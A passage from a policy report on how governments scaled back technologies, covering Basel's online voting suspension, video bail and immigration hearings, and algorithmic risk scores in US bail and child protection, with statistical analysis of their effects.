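| Thurgau | Open to nearly a third of voters | More municipalities, probably from 2027 |
| Geneva | None since 2019 | Parliament voted 78 to 8 to return; target June 2027 |
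| Basel-Stadt | Suspended | Suspension runs to 31 December 2026 |

Neuchâtel alone registered nearly twice as many online voters as Basel had lost. Nationally, about 55,000 people could vote online in November 2025, up from about 27,000 in June 2023 but still just under 1% of the electorate.

Basel's government had decided to open online voting to as many as 30% of the canton's resident voters from the second half of 2026, including about 31,000 more people in the city of Basel. The suspension covers that whole period. Blocking this expansion may have held back growth in Basel more than cutting off existing users did. However, 31,000 was the maximum, and in St Gallen only 7% of eligible residents had registered by February 2025.

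The government's financial case for expanding is close to Pierson's first condition for path dependence. Swiss Post's basic fee stays the same however many people vote online, so each additional voter makes the system look like better value. In August 2025 the government asked parliament for 6.7 million francs to run the trial from 2027 to 2036. Basel's federal licence runs until the vote of June 2027, but the canton does not appear to have announced whether it will resume.

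### What voters abroad lose

In February 2025, 68% of the ballots cast by Basel's voters abroad came in online. On 27 September 2026, with online voting closed, turnout was 22.28% among voters abroad and 49.70% overall, according to the Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Schlussresultat der eidgenössischen und kantonalen Abstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026). Voters abroad may well vote less anyway, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the closure. The March vote allows a rough estimate. If the 2,048 votes lost then were also about 68% of the ballots from abroad, turnout among voters abroad would have been around 29% in March, and September's turnout would be about a quarter lower. This is weak evidence, because turnout also varies with the proposals on the ballot.

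Online voting saved voters abroad from having to post their ballots back, but the card with the codes still travels from Switzerland by post and often arrives far too late. In June, Karger (2026) asked the cantonal government how it had made sure that people who relied on online voting could still take part (*Schriftliche Anfrage betreffend Teilnahme-Möglichkeiten von Auslandschweizerinnen und -Schweizern*). Another request in the Grosser Rat des Kantons Basel-Stadt proposed letting voters print a ballot and post it back, as Italy does. It also asked about voters with impaired sight, who may lose their privacy if they need someone else to fill in a paper ballot.

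The people this failure harmed are also among the strongest supporters of online voting. The Organisation of the Swiss Abroad has campaigned for years to expand it. Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician living in France, stood outside the city hall with a sign about her uncounted vote, but still called online voting "an important connection". In the Netherlands, campaigners pushed to get rid of voting machines, whereas many of Basel's angriest voters want online voting restored.

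## Video hearings in bail, immigration and family courts

People in court can't tell whether appearing by video hurt their case, because nobody knows what the judge would have decided in person. Voters in Basel, by contrast, learned within days that their ballots had gone uncounted. Any harm from video hearings shows up only when someone compares thousands of cases. In Chicago, a lawsuit led researchers to make that comparison, and the court went back to live hearings. The US immigration courts have never made it, although auditors advised them to in 2017.

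### Bail by closed-circuit television

An Illinois court held the first bail hearings by videophone in 1972, and by 2002 more than half of American states allowed video for some criminal proceedings. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) describes how Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted video bail hearings. Until late 1998, judges set bail in police "branch" courts around the city. The county then moved these hearings to one courtroom, Central Bond Court, to make bail amounts more uniform and the process faster. On 1 June 1999, without any prior study of the likely effects, it added closed-circuit television for nearly all felony cases. Live hearings continued only for the most serious charges, mainly homicide and serious sexual assault, where prosecutors could ask the judge to refuse bail.

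Defendants waited in holding pens in the basement of the same building as the judge and appeared on screen from a room a few steps away. The judge saw a black-and-white picture that sometimes flickered, with such poor contrast that dark-skinned defendants were hard to make out. Because defendants had to look at a monitor instead of the camera, they could seem to be avoiding the judge's eyes. An investigator from the public defender's office questioned each defendant for a few seconds, and a lawyer upstairs who had never met the defendant read the answers aloud. The court heard 100 to 150 cases a day. The judge took about 30 seconds on average to decide whether there was probable cause, set the bond (the sum that secures release before trial) and fix the next court date.

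Defence lawyers had long called Central Bond Court a "cattle call". In March 2005 a committee of bar leaders wrote to the chief judge, questioning whether the court was constitutional and asking for it to be abolished. In 2006 Locke Bowman, of Northwestern University's MacArthur Justice Center, filed a federal class action on behalf of all present and future bail applicants. He argued that the hearings violated due process and denied defendants effective help from a lawyer. The officials he sued did not dispute that these claims were legally sound. They argued only that a federal court should stay out of the matter, and they lost that argument.

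The critics lacked evidence that video changed the outcome. In 1997 a New Hampshire court had upheld the use of video for bail hearings, partly because nobody had shown that judges set higher bail in video hearings. Bowman and Shari Diamond, a professor of law and psychology at Northwestern, decided to test this, and in June 2007 a subpoena required the court clerk to hand over the records.

### What the bail study measured

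The records covered 645,117 felony bond decisions from January 1991 to December 2007. Diamond and colleagues adjusted the amounts for inflation and calculated the average bond for each of the 204 months. They then ran an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before a change and tests whether later figures depart from it. The simplest version of their model is linear:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·timeₜ + β₂·interventionₜ + β₃·(time × intervention)ₜ + εₜ

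- Yₜ is the average bond in month t.
- timeₜ is the number of months before or after June 1999, and β₁ is the monthly trend before the change.
- β₀ is the level that the old trend had reached by June 1999.
- interventionₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so β₂ is the sudden jump.
- (time × intervention)ₜ is 0 before the change and then counts the months since, so β₃ is how much the trend itself altered.
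- εₜ is whatever the model leaves unexplained that month.

Unexplained variation tends to be similar from one month to the next, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The researchers corrected for this where they found it, but not completely for armed robbery.

The cases that kept live hearings were the control group, and the linear model fitted them best. Their average bond was about $430,000 in June 1999 and had been rising by $2,044 a month (β₁). The estimated jump (β₂) was $55,494, or 13%, which was not statistically significant. The monthly trend then fell by $3,649 (β₃), so the average bond began to drop by about $1,600 a month.

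Bond amounts in the cases that moved to video followed a curved trend over time, so Diamond and colleagues added squared and cubed time terms for them. They estimated a jump of $20,958, which they give as 51%. Their table puts the expected level in June 1999 at $33,084, which would make the jump 63%, and the article doesn't explain the difference. When they examined six offences separately, the jumps ranged from 54% to 90%, with residential burglary the highest. The share of refusals fell by only about one percentage point, so judges were not simply setting high bonds for people they would previously have refused bail.

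The effect also lasted. The average bond in these cases had been falling by about 0.66% a month before June 1999 but barely fell afterwards, so the gap between it and the lower level predicted by the old trend kept growing.

### How far to trust the result

Hatton (2020), in *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions*, looked for other American research on the question and found none. Hatton mainly criticises the Chicago study for not controlling for defendants' criminal records or missed court dates, which affect bail. This omission would be a serious problem if bonds had risen gradually over several years, but it is a weaker objection to a sudden jump. To produce the jump, the mix of defendants would have had to change abruptly in the same month, and for burglary and robbery but not for murder.

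The move to Central Bond Court is a bigger worry. It happened months before the cameras arrived and probably changed which judges set the bonds, so it may account for part of the rise. The control group should help rule this out, but it contains less than 3% of the cases, and its average is so imprecise that the published standard error is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%. The control group's trend also reversed at the changeover, which suggests that something besides video was affecting bonds in serious cases. In addition, a curve with cubed terms can bend sharply near a break, which makes the size of the jump sensitive to the choice of model. A rise that appeared in all six offences at once is hard to explain away, but the 51% figure is less exact than it looks.

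Even if video caused the rise, the study cannot show which part of the arrangement was responsible. Possible causes include poor picture quality and the distance between defendants and their lawyers. In an experiment that Diamond and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned lawyers to some defendants who appeared by video at bail reviews. Those with a lawyer in the courtroom were more likely to have their bail reduced and to be released without paying. The cause affects what a court should do next, because better cameras would fix a poor picture but would not let defendants whisper to a lawyer in another room.

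The study also measured only bail amounts, not how many more people stayed in jail. Bowman, who co-wrote it, had filed the class action and so had a stake in the result, although the data came from the clerk's own files.

### December 2008

All the lawyers in the case received the preliminary results on 11 December 2008. The next day the *Chicago Tribune* reported them under the headline "Video Bond Court to End". On 15 December defendants began appearing in person again, and the federal court dismissed the lawsuit as moot.

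The study was probably not the only reason the county largely gave up video, though Hatton writes that it did so "as a result of that study". The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Chief Judge Evans announces sweeping reforms to bail setting procedures* lists several other changes that took effect on the same day, including a second weekday session, a different courtroom and a larger role for pretrial staff. Five other offices, among them the sheriff's and the police department, had agreed to support the plan. Officials could hardly have arranged all this in a day. The announcement mentions neither the study nor the lawsuit, and Chief Judge Timothy Evans justified the reforms by national standards, calling the old system "woefully inadequate". More likely, two and a half years of litigation, with a hearing on the evidence approaching, had already pushed the court towards live hearings, and the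 study's results removed any remaining reason to resist.

Nearly every condition that might predict a rollback was present. Ending video hearings was easy because the defendants were already downstairs, and the chief judge could do it by his own order. Bar leaders and a legal centre had taken up the cause of people who could not easily organise, and a subpoena had led to a measurement of the harm. Because these conditions were all present at once, the case can't show which of them mattered.

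Because the county withdrew voluntarily, no court ruled on whether its video hearings were constitutional, and no other courthouse had to change anything. The order that ended video hearings also gave judges a risk score for each person arrested on a felony charge. Such scores later became controversial too.

### Immigration courts

Immigration judges work for the US Department of Justice and decide whether people whom the government wants to deport may stay. Federal law allows them to hold hearings by video without the person's consent. Like judges in the bail court, they often have to judge whether someone is believable.

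Diamond and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Walsh and Walsh of asylum decisions from 2004 and 2005. People who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to win asylum as people who appeared by video. But the great majority of hearings were in person, and it is unclear how cases were assigned to video. If people with weaker cases were more likely to appear by video, they would have lost more often anyway.

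Recent figures show how large this selection problem can be. In *Immigration Courts* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed hearings from October 2021 to September 2025.

| Hearings, fiscal years 2022 to 2025 | Number | Share held remotely |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,959,000 | 37% |
| People not in detention | 5,228,000 | 32% |
| People in detention | 731,000 | 73% |
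| People in detention, Chicago only | 10,500 | 90% |
| Full hearings on the merits of a case | 965,000 | About 50% |

The law requires the government to detain certain groups, including people with some criminal convictions, and these groups may have weaker claims to stay in the country. Simply comparing remote and in-person results would therefore mix the effect of video with the effect of whatever led to detention. A court that switched its hearings to video on a fixed date, as Cook County did, would allow a better test.

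The immigration courts have not tried to measure whether remote hearings affect outcomes. In 2017 GAO recommended that they use their data to do so, the only one of its four recommendations on remote hearings that they did not carry out. Officials looked at appeals instead and found that fewer than 1% of those in 2019 and 2020 raised a problem with the way the hearing was held. This doesn't answer the question, because people can't appeal against an effect they don't know about. A defendant in Central Bond Court could have complained about the flickering screen, but would not have known that the bond was 50% higher than it would have been in person.

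GAO's 2026 report does not measure outcomes. The auditors watched 22 hearings and interviewed immigration judges, government lawyers and private lawyers who represent immigrants. Seven of the hearings had minor technical faults, none of which caused a postponement. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the benefits outweighed the problems, but the auditors did not interview immigrants. Video hearings do help some immigrants. People in areas with few immigration lawyers can hire one from far away, and someone living in Alaska appeared before a court in Washington State without travelling there.

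The most serious fault officials described is with interpretation. In a courtroom, an interpreter can speak into the person's headphones while others are talking. The remote system can't do this while making the required recording, so everyone has to pause for the interpreter after each statement, and a hearing can take two or three times as long. About 2 million of the 2.2 million remote hearings were for people who did not speak English, so the courts must lose some of the time video is supposed to save.

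Returning to in-person hearings would be much harder for these courts than it was for Cook County. Detention centres can be far from court, and the immigration courts have built their work around remote hearings, as Pierson's account of path dependence would predict. Three centres hold only video hearings. One judge told GAO that she had no assigned courtroom, and government lawyers in Minnesota also handle cases in California, Texas and Virginia. In Chicago, where the county court abandoned video for bail in 2008, nine in ten immigration hearings for detained people are remote.

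The number of remote hearings grew by almost 50% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, but in-person hearings grew by almost 250%, so the remote share fell from about half to roughly 30% without anyone ordering a rollback. Officials attribute the growth in hearings to the end of the pandemic and to earlier immigration policies that produced more cases. In March 2025 the agency that runs the courts cancelled its 2022 guidance on how judges should handle requests to appear remotely. Judges had always decided these requests themselves, and judges at the same court can differ widely. One may require lawyers to attend everything in person, while another lets them join routine hearings by video.

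### After the pandemic

Courts adopted video much faster in 2020, when the pandemic closed their buildings. Several have since reduced its use, though none of the reductions described here followed a failure like the one in Chicago.

US federal trial courts barred the public from following proceedings remotely until temporary rules lifted the ban during the pandemic. In May 2023 a committee of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, found that the emergency no longer affected the courts' work. According to *Federal Judiciary To End Pandemic-Era Remote Access*, a news summary from that month, the public lost remote access to criminal cases on 10 May and was to lose it for other cases on 21 September. The timing followed from the end of the emergency rule. Bloomberg Law reported that most courts had already stopped using remote video and audio in criminal cases.

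The judges then decided to keep a little of the remote access. The policy that the U.S. Courts announced in *Judicial Conference Revises Policy to Expand Remote Audio Access* (2023) gave the public more access to civil and bankruptcy cases than it had before 2020. The public may listen live with the judge's permission, but not while a witness is testifying. By this report's definitions, that is a narrowing, not a rollback. The change also affected spectators more than participants. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont told users that parties and lawyers could still take part remotely if the judge agreed. The distinction between spectators and participants was not always clear, however, and in May 2023 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois announced that it had to modify its mix of video and in-person motion hearings.

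Judges' preferences probably explain why the courts kept so little. Before 2020, only two federal appeals courts streamed their arguments. By 2023 all thirteen did, so the judiciary was willing to accept remote listeners where no witnesses appear. The Judicial Conference still opposes bills that would bring cameras into federal courtrooms, and has cited the danger of AI deepfakes (Law360, *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*).

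In Toronto, judges' preference seems to have mattered most. In February 2026 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice announced in *Short Family Motions to Be Heard in Person in Toronto* (2026) that short motions in family cases, on matters such as parenting schedules or disclosure of documents, would return to the courtroom from 2 April. A judge may allow a virtual hearing only for "clear and compelling reasons", and the court won't consider requests made in the last two weeks before the hearing. The court gave no reason for the change and mentioned neither a failure nor an expiring emergency rule.

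In *When courts turn back the clock*, the family lawyer Alexander (2026) lists the usual arguments for the courtroom. Its formality encourages people to settle, they interrupt each other less, and they take the proceedings more seriously. He thinks clear rules and a mute button could solve most of the problems with video, and that short motions are best suited to it. He also points out that in-person hearings are likely to add to judges' heavy workload. Alexander advocates virtual hearings, so his account of the other side may be incomplete. But if he is right about the judges' reasons, they were mainly concerned about control of their courtrooms, which they can observe directly, while litigants pay for the travel and the lost day's work.

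California courts, by contrast, still hold many hearings remotely. They recorded 1,195,889 remote civil proceedings and 550,399 criminal ones between September 2024 and August 2025, nearly 1.75 million in all, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report on the Use of Remote Technology in Civil and Criminal Actions* (2025). The total is approximate because a few of the state's 58 counties sent no figures and a hearing counts as remote if even one person joined by video or phone.

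California's permission for remote hearings began as an emergency rule in April 2020. Since 2021 it has depended on temporary laws, which legislators have extended each time. CalMatters (2024) reported that the main opponents were public defenders' associations and the Service Employees International Union, which represents about 15,000 court workers. They accepted video for routine matters but objected to it in more serious proceedings. Public defenders said a screen hides a person's demeanour and could conceal someone coaching a witness. Court reporters, who need a word-for-word record to protect their licences, said they sometimes could not hear. Senator Tom Umberg, who wanted to make remote hearings permanent, responded by including safeguards in a 2024 bill on criminal hearings. The bill required a court reporter in the courtroom, who could pause the hearing if the sound was poor, and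 let defendants attend in person.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 174* (2026), which the governor signed in June 2026, extends the permission to January 2032. In ordinary civil cases a court may not force anyone to appear remotely. From January 2027 a judge who requires someone to attend in person must record a reason, whereas in Toronto the person who wants to appear remotely must give one. Central Bond Court gave most felony defendants no choice about appearing by video. Whether people had a choice probably explains much of the difference in how they received the technology, since those with a choice can avoid video if they expect to do badly on screen.

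The evidence that Californians are satisfied with remote hearings is weaker than it first appears. The council's press release, *Report Shows Strong Support for Remote Court Proceedings* (2026), calls users' experience overwhelmingly positive, based on 44,526 responses to a survey on the Zoom platform. But 56% of the responses came from court workers. Only 1.7% of all respondents reported a problem with sound. In Los Angeles, which has its own platform and surveys only users from outside the court, 16.6% of 8,913 respondents had trouble with sound or picture. Neither survey covered what the judge decided, so neither could detect the kind of harm that Diamond and colleagues found.

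End dates have shaped California's rules on remote hearings. The hearings would have lost their legal basis without a new law every year or two, so opponents could ask for something in return for renewal. In 2022, Umberg persuaded the Senate to reject his own bill after an amendment that would have forced patients in state mental hospitals to attend in person. In Cook County, by contrast, the 1999 order had no end date, and video bail hearings continued for more than nine years because nobody had to renew them.

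## Risk scores in bail and child protection

Cook County's 2008 order returned felony defendants to in-person hearings and gave judges a risk score for each one. A judge has to work with the picture from a video link but can ignore a score. Bail courts and child protection agencies use risk scores as advice, unlike the automated systems that have sent out benefit debts with no human check. Officials may therefore stop relying on a score years before anyone withdraws it.

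### How a score becomes a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score used in many American courts, is simple enough to work out by hand. Researchers at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). They kept the nine factors that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. Factors that predict an event more strongly carry more points.

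Take a 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting who has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the project that supports the tool, give this result:

| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
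| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag (cut-off: 4 points) |

The pending charge adds more points than any other factor in this example, although it is only an accusation. If prosecutors had dropped it the day before the shoplifting arrest, the point total for risk of a new arrest would have been 4 instead of 7, and the score would have been 3 instead of 5.

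To turn the scores into a recommendation, each local court system writes a policy that matches each combination of scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix. Because these policies are local, two courts can make different recommendations for the same defendant from identical scores. Judges may depart from the recommendation.

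### Why reformers wanted scores, and why others objected

Under cash bail, defendants go home only if they can pay, whatever danger they pose. The Arnold Foundation argued that this kept low-risk people in jail for long periods while high-risk people often went free. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore non-profit, campaigned to replace cash bail with risk scores. Simonite (2020) reported in *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* that New Jersey adopted the scores in 2014, partly at the institute's urging, and that its advocacy helped them spread to most states. The institute expected judges to release more people once they saw data showing that most released defendants come back to court and stay out of trouble.

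The scores are only moderately accurate. Researchers usually measure their accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed on release had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who succeeded (Connecticut Sentencing Commission, 2020). Tossing a coin would give 0.5. Most pretrial tools reach the high 0.60s or low 0.70s, so they rank the wrong person as riskier in about three such pairs out of ten.

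The argument about race intensified when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new offence over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for Black and white defendants.

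Both sides could be right, as a simple example shows. Suppose police later re-arrest 50 of every 100 people in one group and 20 of every 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are later re-arrested, and 60% of the people it flags are re-arrested. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 30 are re-arrested and 20 are not, so it flags 40% of those who are not re-arrested. In the second group it flags 20 people, of whom 12 are re-arrested and 8 are not, so it flags only 10% of those who are not re-arrested. As long as re-arrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can make all three of these rates equal across the groups.

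Whether COMPAS had failed depended on which kind of equality people cared about, so its defenders always had a reasonable answer. Repairing the tool can't settle such a dispute, because improving one rate makes another worse. In the Dutch demonstration, by contrast, campaigners changed a vote count, and nobody could argue that the machine had worked correctly.

The PSA does not use race as an input, but arrests and convictions partly reflect where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the PSA predicted about as well as other tools that criminal justice agencies accept. Race affected how well it predicted missed court dates, but the study concluded that this difference did not lead to disparate impact, meaning worse treatment of one group in practice.

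### The year opinion turned

On 7 February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for pretrial risk assessment tools. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), it acknowledged that civil rights groups, researchers and people who had been through the system had objected about three years earlier, and that it had not really listened. Some places that adopted its programme had released many more people, but many places had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute wrote that "we were wrong for having risk tools" in the programme. It had always opposed using scores to decide who stays in jail, and it now also opposed using them to set curfews, drug tests or electronic monitoring.

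The institute blamed the data, which in its view carried structural racism into all tools "regardless of their science, brand, or age", so repairing a tool could not meet its objection. It had encouraged many courts to use the scores, but it ran no courts itself and could only invite those using scores to talk.

A 2018 California law would have replaced cash bail with release decisions based on risk, but bail companies gathered enough signatures to suspend it and force a referendum, Proposition 25. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. The bail industry had a financial interest in that result, but some civil rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch, had also opposed the law because they distrusted risk scores.

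The vote blocked a law that had never taken effect, so it was not a rollback. Cash bail remained, as did the scores that counties were already using. Another state law, Senate Bill 36, requires agencies that use a pretrial score to validate it at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, and the council reports each year on outcomes and possible bias. The San Francisco Superior Court has announced that the city's probation department would use the PSA to recommend whether to release people before their first court appearance.

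### Advice that judges stopped taking

In Kentucky, the risk score lost much of its influence even though no one withdrew it. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points after the state made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

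The pattern in Kentucky also appeared in New Jersey, where Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 detention hearings in one virtual courtroom and found that judges commonly departed from the PSA's recommendations. One courtroom can't represent a state, but Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, concluded more generally that the way jurisdictions introduced these tools has limited what the tools could achieve.

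A bail score should be easy to withdraw because judges already make the decision and can do so without it. Withdrawal is also less urgent, since a judge who distrusts the score can ignore it without asking anyone. The score then stays in the file, and neither the vendor nor the court administration has to admit a mistake. Kentucky would not be counted as a rollback, even though the score's effect on release had shrunk by more than half.

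### Bail scores in 2026

American states have kept bail scores, and some are extending them. *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026), a presentation by a researcher at the free-market R Street Institute, lists 24 states, including Hawaii, whose bail laws provide for pretrial risk assessment. Multnomah County, Oregon, introduced the PSA sometime between January 2022 and March 2025, according to JSP's *Transforming Multnomah County’s Pretrial System*. The Montana Office of Court Administrator (2026) reports 1,185 completed assessments in Missoula in 2025, with between 286 and 312 in each quarter.

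Oklahoma has gone furthest, requiring its courts to consider validated risk assessments when they set conditions of release from 1 January 2027 (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Public Protection Act Signed into Law*, 2026). While the bill was before the legislature, ALEC, an association of state legislators that drafts model laws, described it as requiring courts to document any departure from the assessment (*States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform*, 2026). The campaign group Right on Crime stresses that judges keep full discretion. Having to write down a reason makes ignoring the score slightly more trouble, and might slow the drift that Stevenson saw in Kentucky.

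The argument for scores has nearly reversed since 2014. Reformers first promoted them as a way to release more people, but in Oklahoma, Representative Erick Harris defended the new law as a way of "preventing dangerous criminals from slipping through the cracks". The politics of bail had also changed. The Marshall Project (2026), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, reported in February that political leaders, including President Trump, regularly describe release without cash bail as a public danger. It also reported that Texas had passed a law requiring money bail for certain misdemeanours after heavy lobbying by the bail industry. Scores can be used to support either position, because the court chooses which scores lead to release. This probably helped bail scores outlast the loss of their most prominent early advocate.

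Some critics find the scores too lenient, including many prosecutors in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who held that view of the PSA. The district court there responded that judges use it only to set conditions such as an ankle monitor, not to decide whether someone stays in jail. KOB 4's *Court ‘clarifies’ how judges use tool in pretrial detention hearings* quotes the chief judge calling this the correction of a misconception. The statement narrowed the tool's use only if some judges had been using it to detain people.

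Some errors are easier to notice than others, and the Albuquerque complaint reflects this. When a defendant with a low score commits a crime after release, the victim, the police and often the press know about it. But nobody, including the defendant, can know whether someone jailed with a high score would have caused trouble if released. So a bail score's visible failures mostly push courts towards caution, regardless of how often it makes each kind of error.

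### Illinois, Oregon and Allegheny County

Child protection agencies use scores to decide which children need attention first. Three American agencies used broadly similar tools, faced bad publicity or doubts about them, and made different decisions.

Illinois was the first to stop using its risk score. Its Department of Children and Family Services used Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the Florida non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, MindShare Technology. In December 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the program had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury within two years, and had rated 369 children under nine at 100%. Some children died whom the program had not marked as being in great danger. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the contract, saying that the program "wasn't predicting any of the bad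 cases".

People could recognize that failure without a statistician's help. A state doesn't lose thousands of children in two years, and each death the program hadn't flagged had its own news story. The agency could also do little to fix the formula, because it belonged to the supplier. It could demand a better program or end the contract, which a director can do without a vote.

Oregon built its own tool, the Safety at Screening Tool, and introduced it in 2018. Staff answering the child abuse hotline saw a score as they decided whether to send an investigator. The state modelled it on the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, but used only child welfare records and added a correction meant to reduce racial bias. On 29 April 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of the Allegheny tool. Within weeks Oregon's human services department emailed staff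 that they would stop using Oregon's tool at the end of June.

The Associated Press story was probably only part of the reason Oregon dropped its tool. The department wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated, and was moving to Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that many other states already used. A spokesman said the old score could not be combined with the new method. The department is unlikely to have planned such a change in a few weeks, so the story may have hastened a decision that was already close. Under this report's definitions, the change was a rollback because standard questions are a simpler and older method, though hotline staff did not return to unaided judgement.

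Allegheny County, the focus of the story, kept its tool. Its Department of Human Services has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, and the county's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it as in use in late October 2026. The tool scores only reports that raise a risk of harm but do not allege abuse, which state law lets the county either investigate or dismiss. Staff see the score and decide, but the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

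What the score predicts is also open to dispute. The county's page describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In a research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it more precisely as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Harm is one reason judges remove children, but removal also depends on who reports a family and how officials respond. If officials have treated some families more strictly than others, the model will learn that pattern.

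The Associated Press based its story on research at Carnegie Mellon University that used data from the county. The researchers found that in its first years the tool had marked a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, and that staff had disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. County officials called the findings hypothetical because staff could always overrule the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union later reported further problems, including higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*. In early 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against disabled people.

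### Why Allegheny kept its tool

Allegheny had far more at stake in its tool than Illinois or Oregon did. It had chosen the developers through a public tender, with money from a local foundation, and had commissioned two outside evaluations and an ethical review. It describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare and has advised other governments considering similar tools. Withdrawing it would have meant telling those governments and the foundation that the county had been wrong.

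The county could also change the tool. In December 2018 it introduced a second version, partly in response to an outside evaluation, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). In 2022 officials could therefore say that criticism of the early years concerned a tool they had already replaced. Oregon also owned its tool and had adjusted it for fairness, but still dropped it. Even so, ownership lets an agency change a tool rather than only defend or drop it, an option Illinois barely had.

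Allegheny's openness both hurt and helped it. The data it shared let the Carnegie Mellon researchers find the disparities, and Allegheny, not Oregon, became the subject of the story. But its officials could also point to a record of outside scrutiny. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, tested whether the tool had made screening more accurate. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures track what adults did next, not whether the child was safe, but Illinois had no comparable evaluation to cite in response to its headlines. The same two Stanford researchers led a second evaluation, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) has summarised.

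Legal exposure explains less about whether agencies keep or drop their tools. Allegheny kept its tool after attracting the Justice Department's attention, while Oregon dropped its tool without facing a comparable inquiry. Families in Allegheny are badly placed to sue because the county does not tell them their scores, so a parent who suspects that a disability raised the score has no number to contest.

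Several of the best-known cancellations in child protection happened before a tool was in regular use. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated government systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, including five in child protection, four of which they studied in depth. Illinois had been using its program, but Denmark, New Zealand and the London borough of Hackney decided not to pursue or use theirs. Rhema Vaithianathan led the research behind the New Zealand model and later led the Allegheny team. New Zealand rejected its model at the outset, whereas Allegheny has spent ten years using a tool built with the same kind of expertise, which fits Pierson's view that early decisions carry the most weight.

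### Comparing scores with human judgement

Defenders of risk scores argue that when an agency withdraws one, a judge or call screener is left to decide alone, and they also make mistakes, which nobody counts. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill's ethical review of the Allegheny tool relied mainly on this comparison, finding the tool appropriate because it was more accurate than what the county had done before.

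Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested the same argument on bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a machine-learning model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and compared its choices with those of the judges. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. They started with the defendants released by lenient judges, because those defendants' later conduct is on record. The model chose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and the researchers then checked whether it had chosen better than that judge.

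"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports simulations on New York data in which a risk model reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no rise in missed court dates. Judges were releasing many of the defendants whom the model rated riskiest.

This is strong evidence that unaided judges make avoidable errors, but weaker evidence for the scores that courts use. The simulation assumes that the model's recommendations are followed, and judges in Kentucky and New Jersey often didn't follow the scores they were given. The model was also far more complex than the PSA, a nine-factor checklist, so the PSA may not have the same advantage over judges.

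In child protection, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that staff reduced the racial disparity that the algorithm alone would have produced. Over four years of Allegheny's call screening, following the algorithm alone would have led to a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Staff reduced it to 9%. They looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they took to be the tool's weaknesses, a practice that Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, class as an informal kind of repair.

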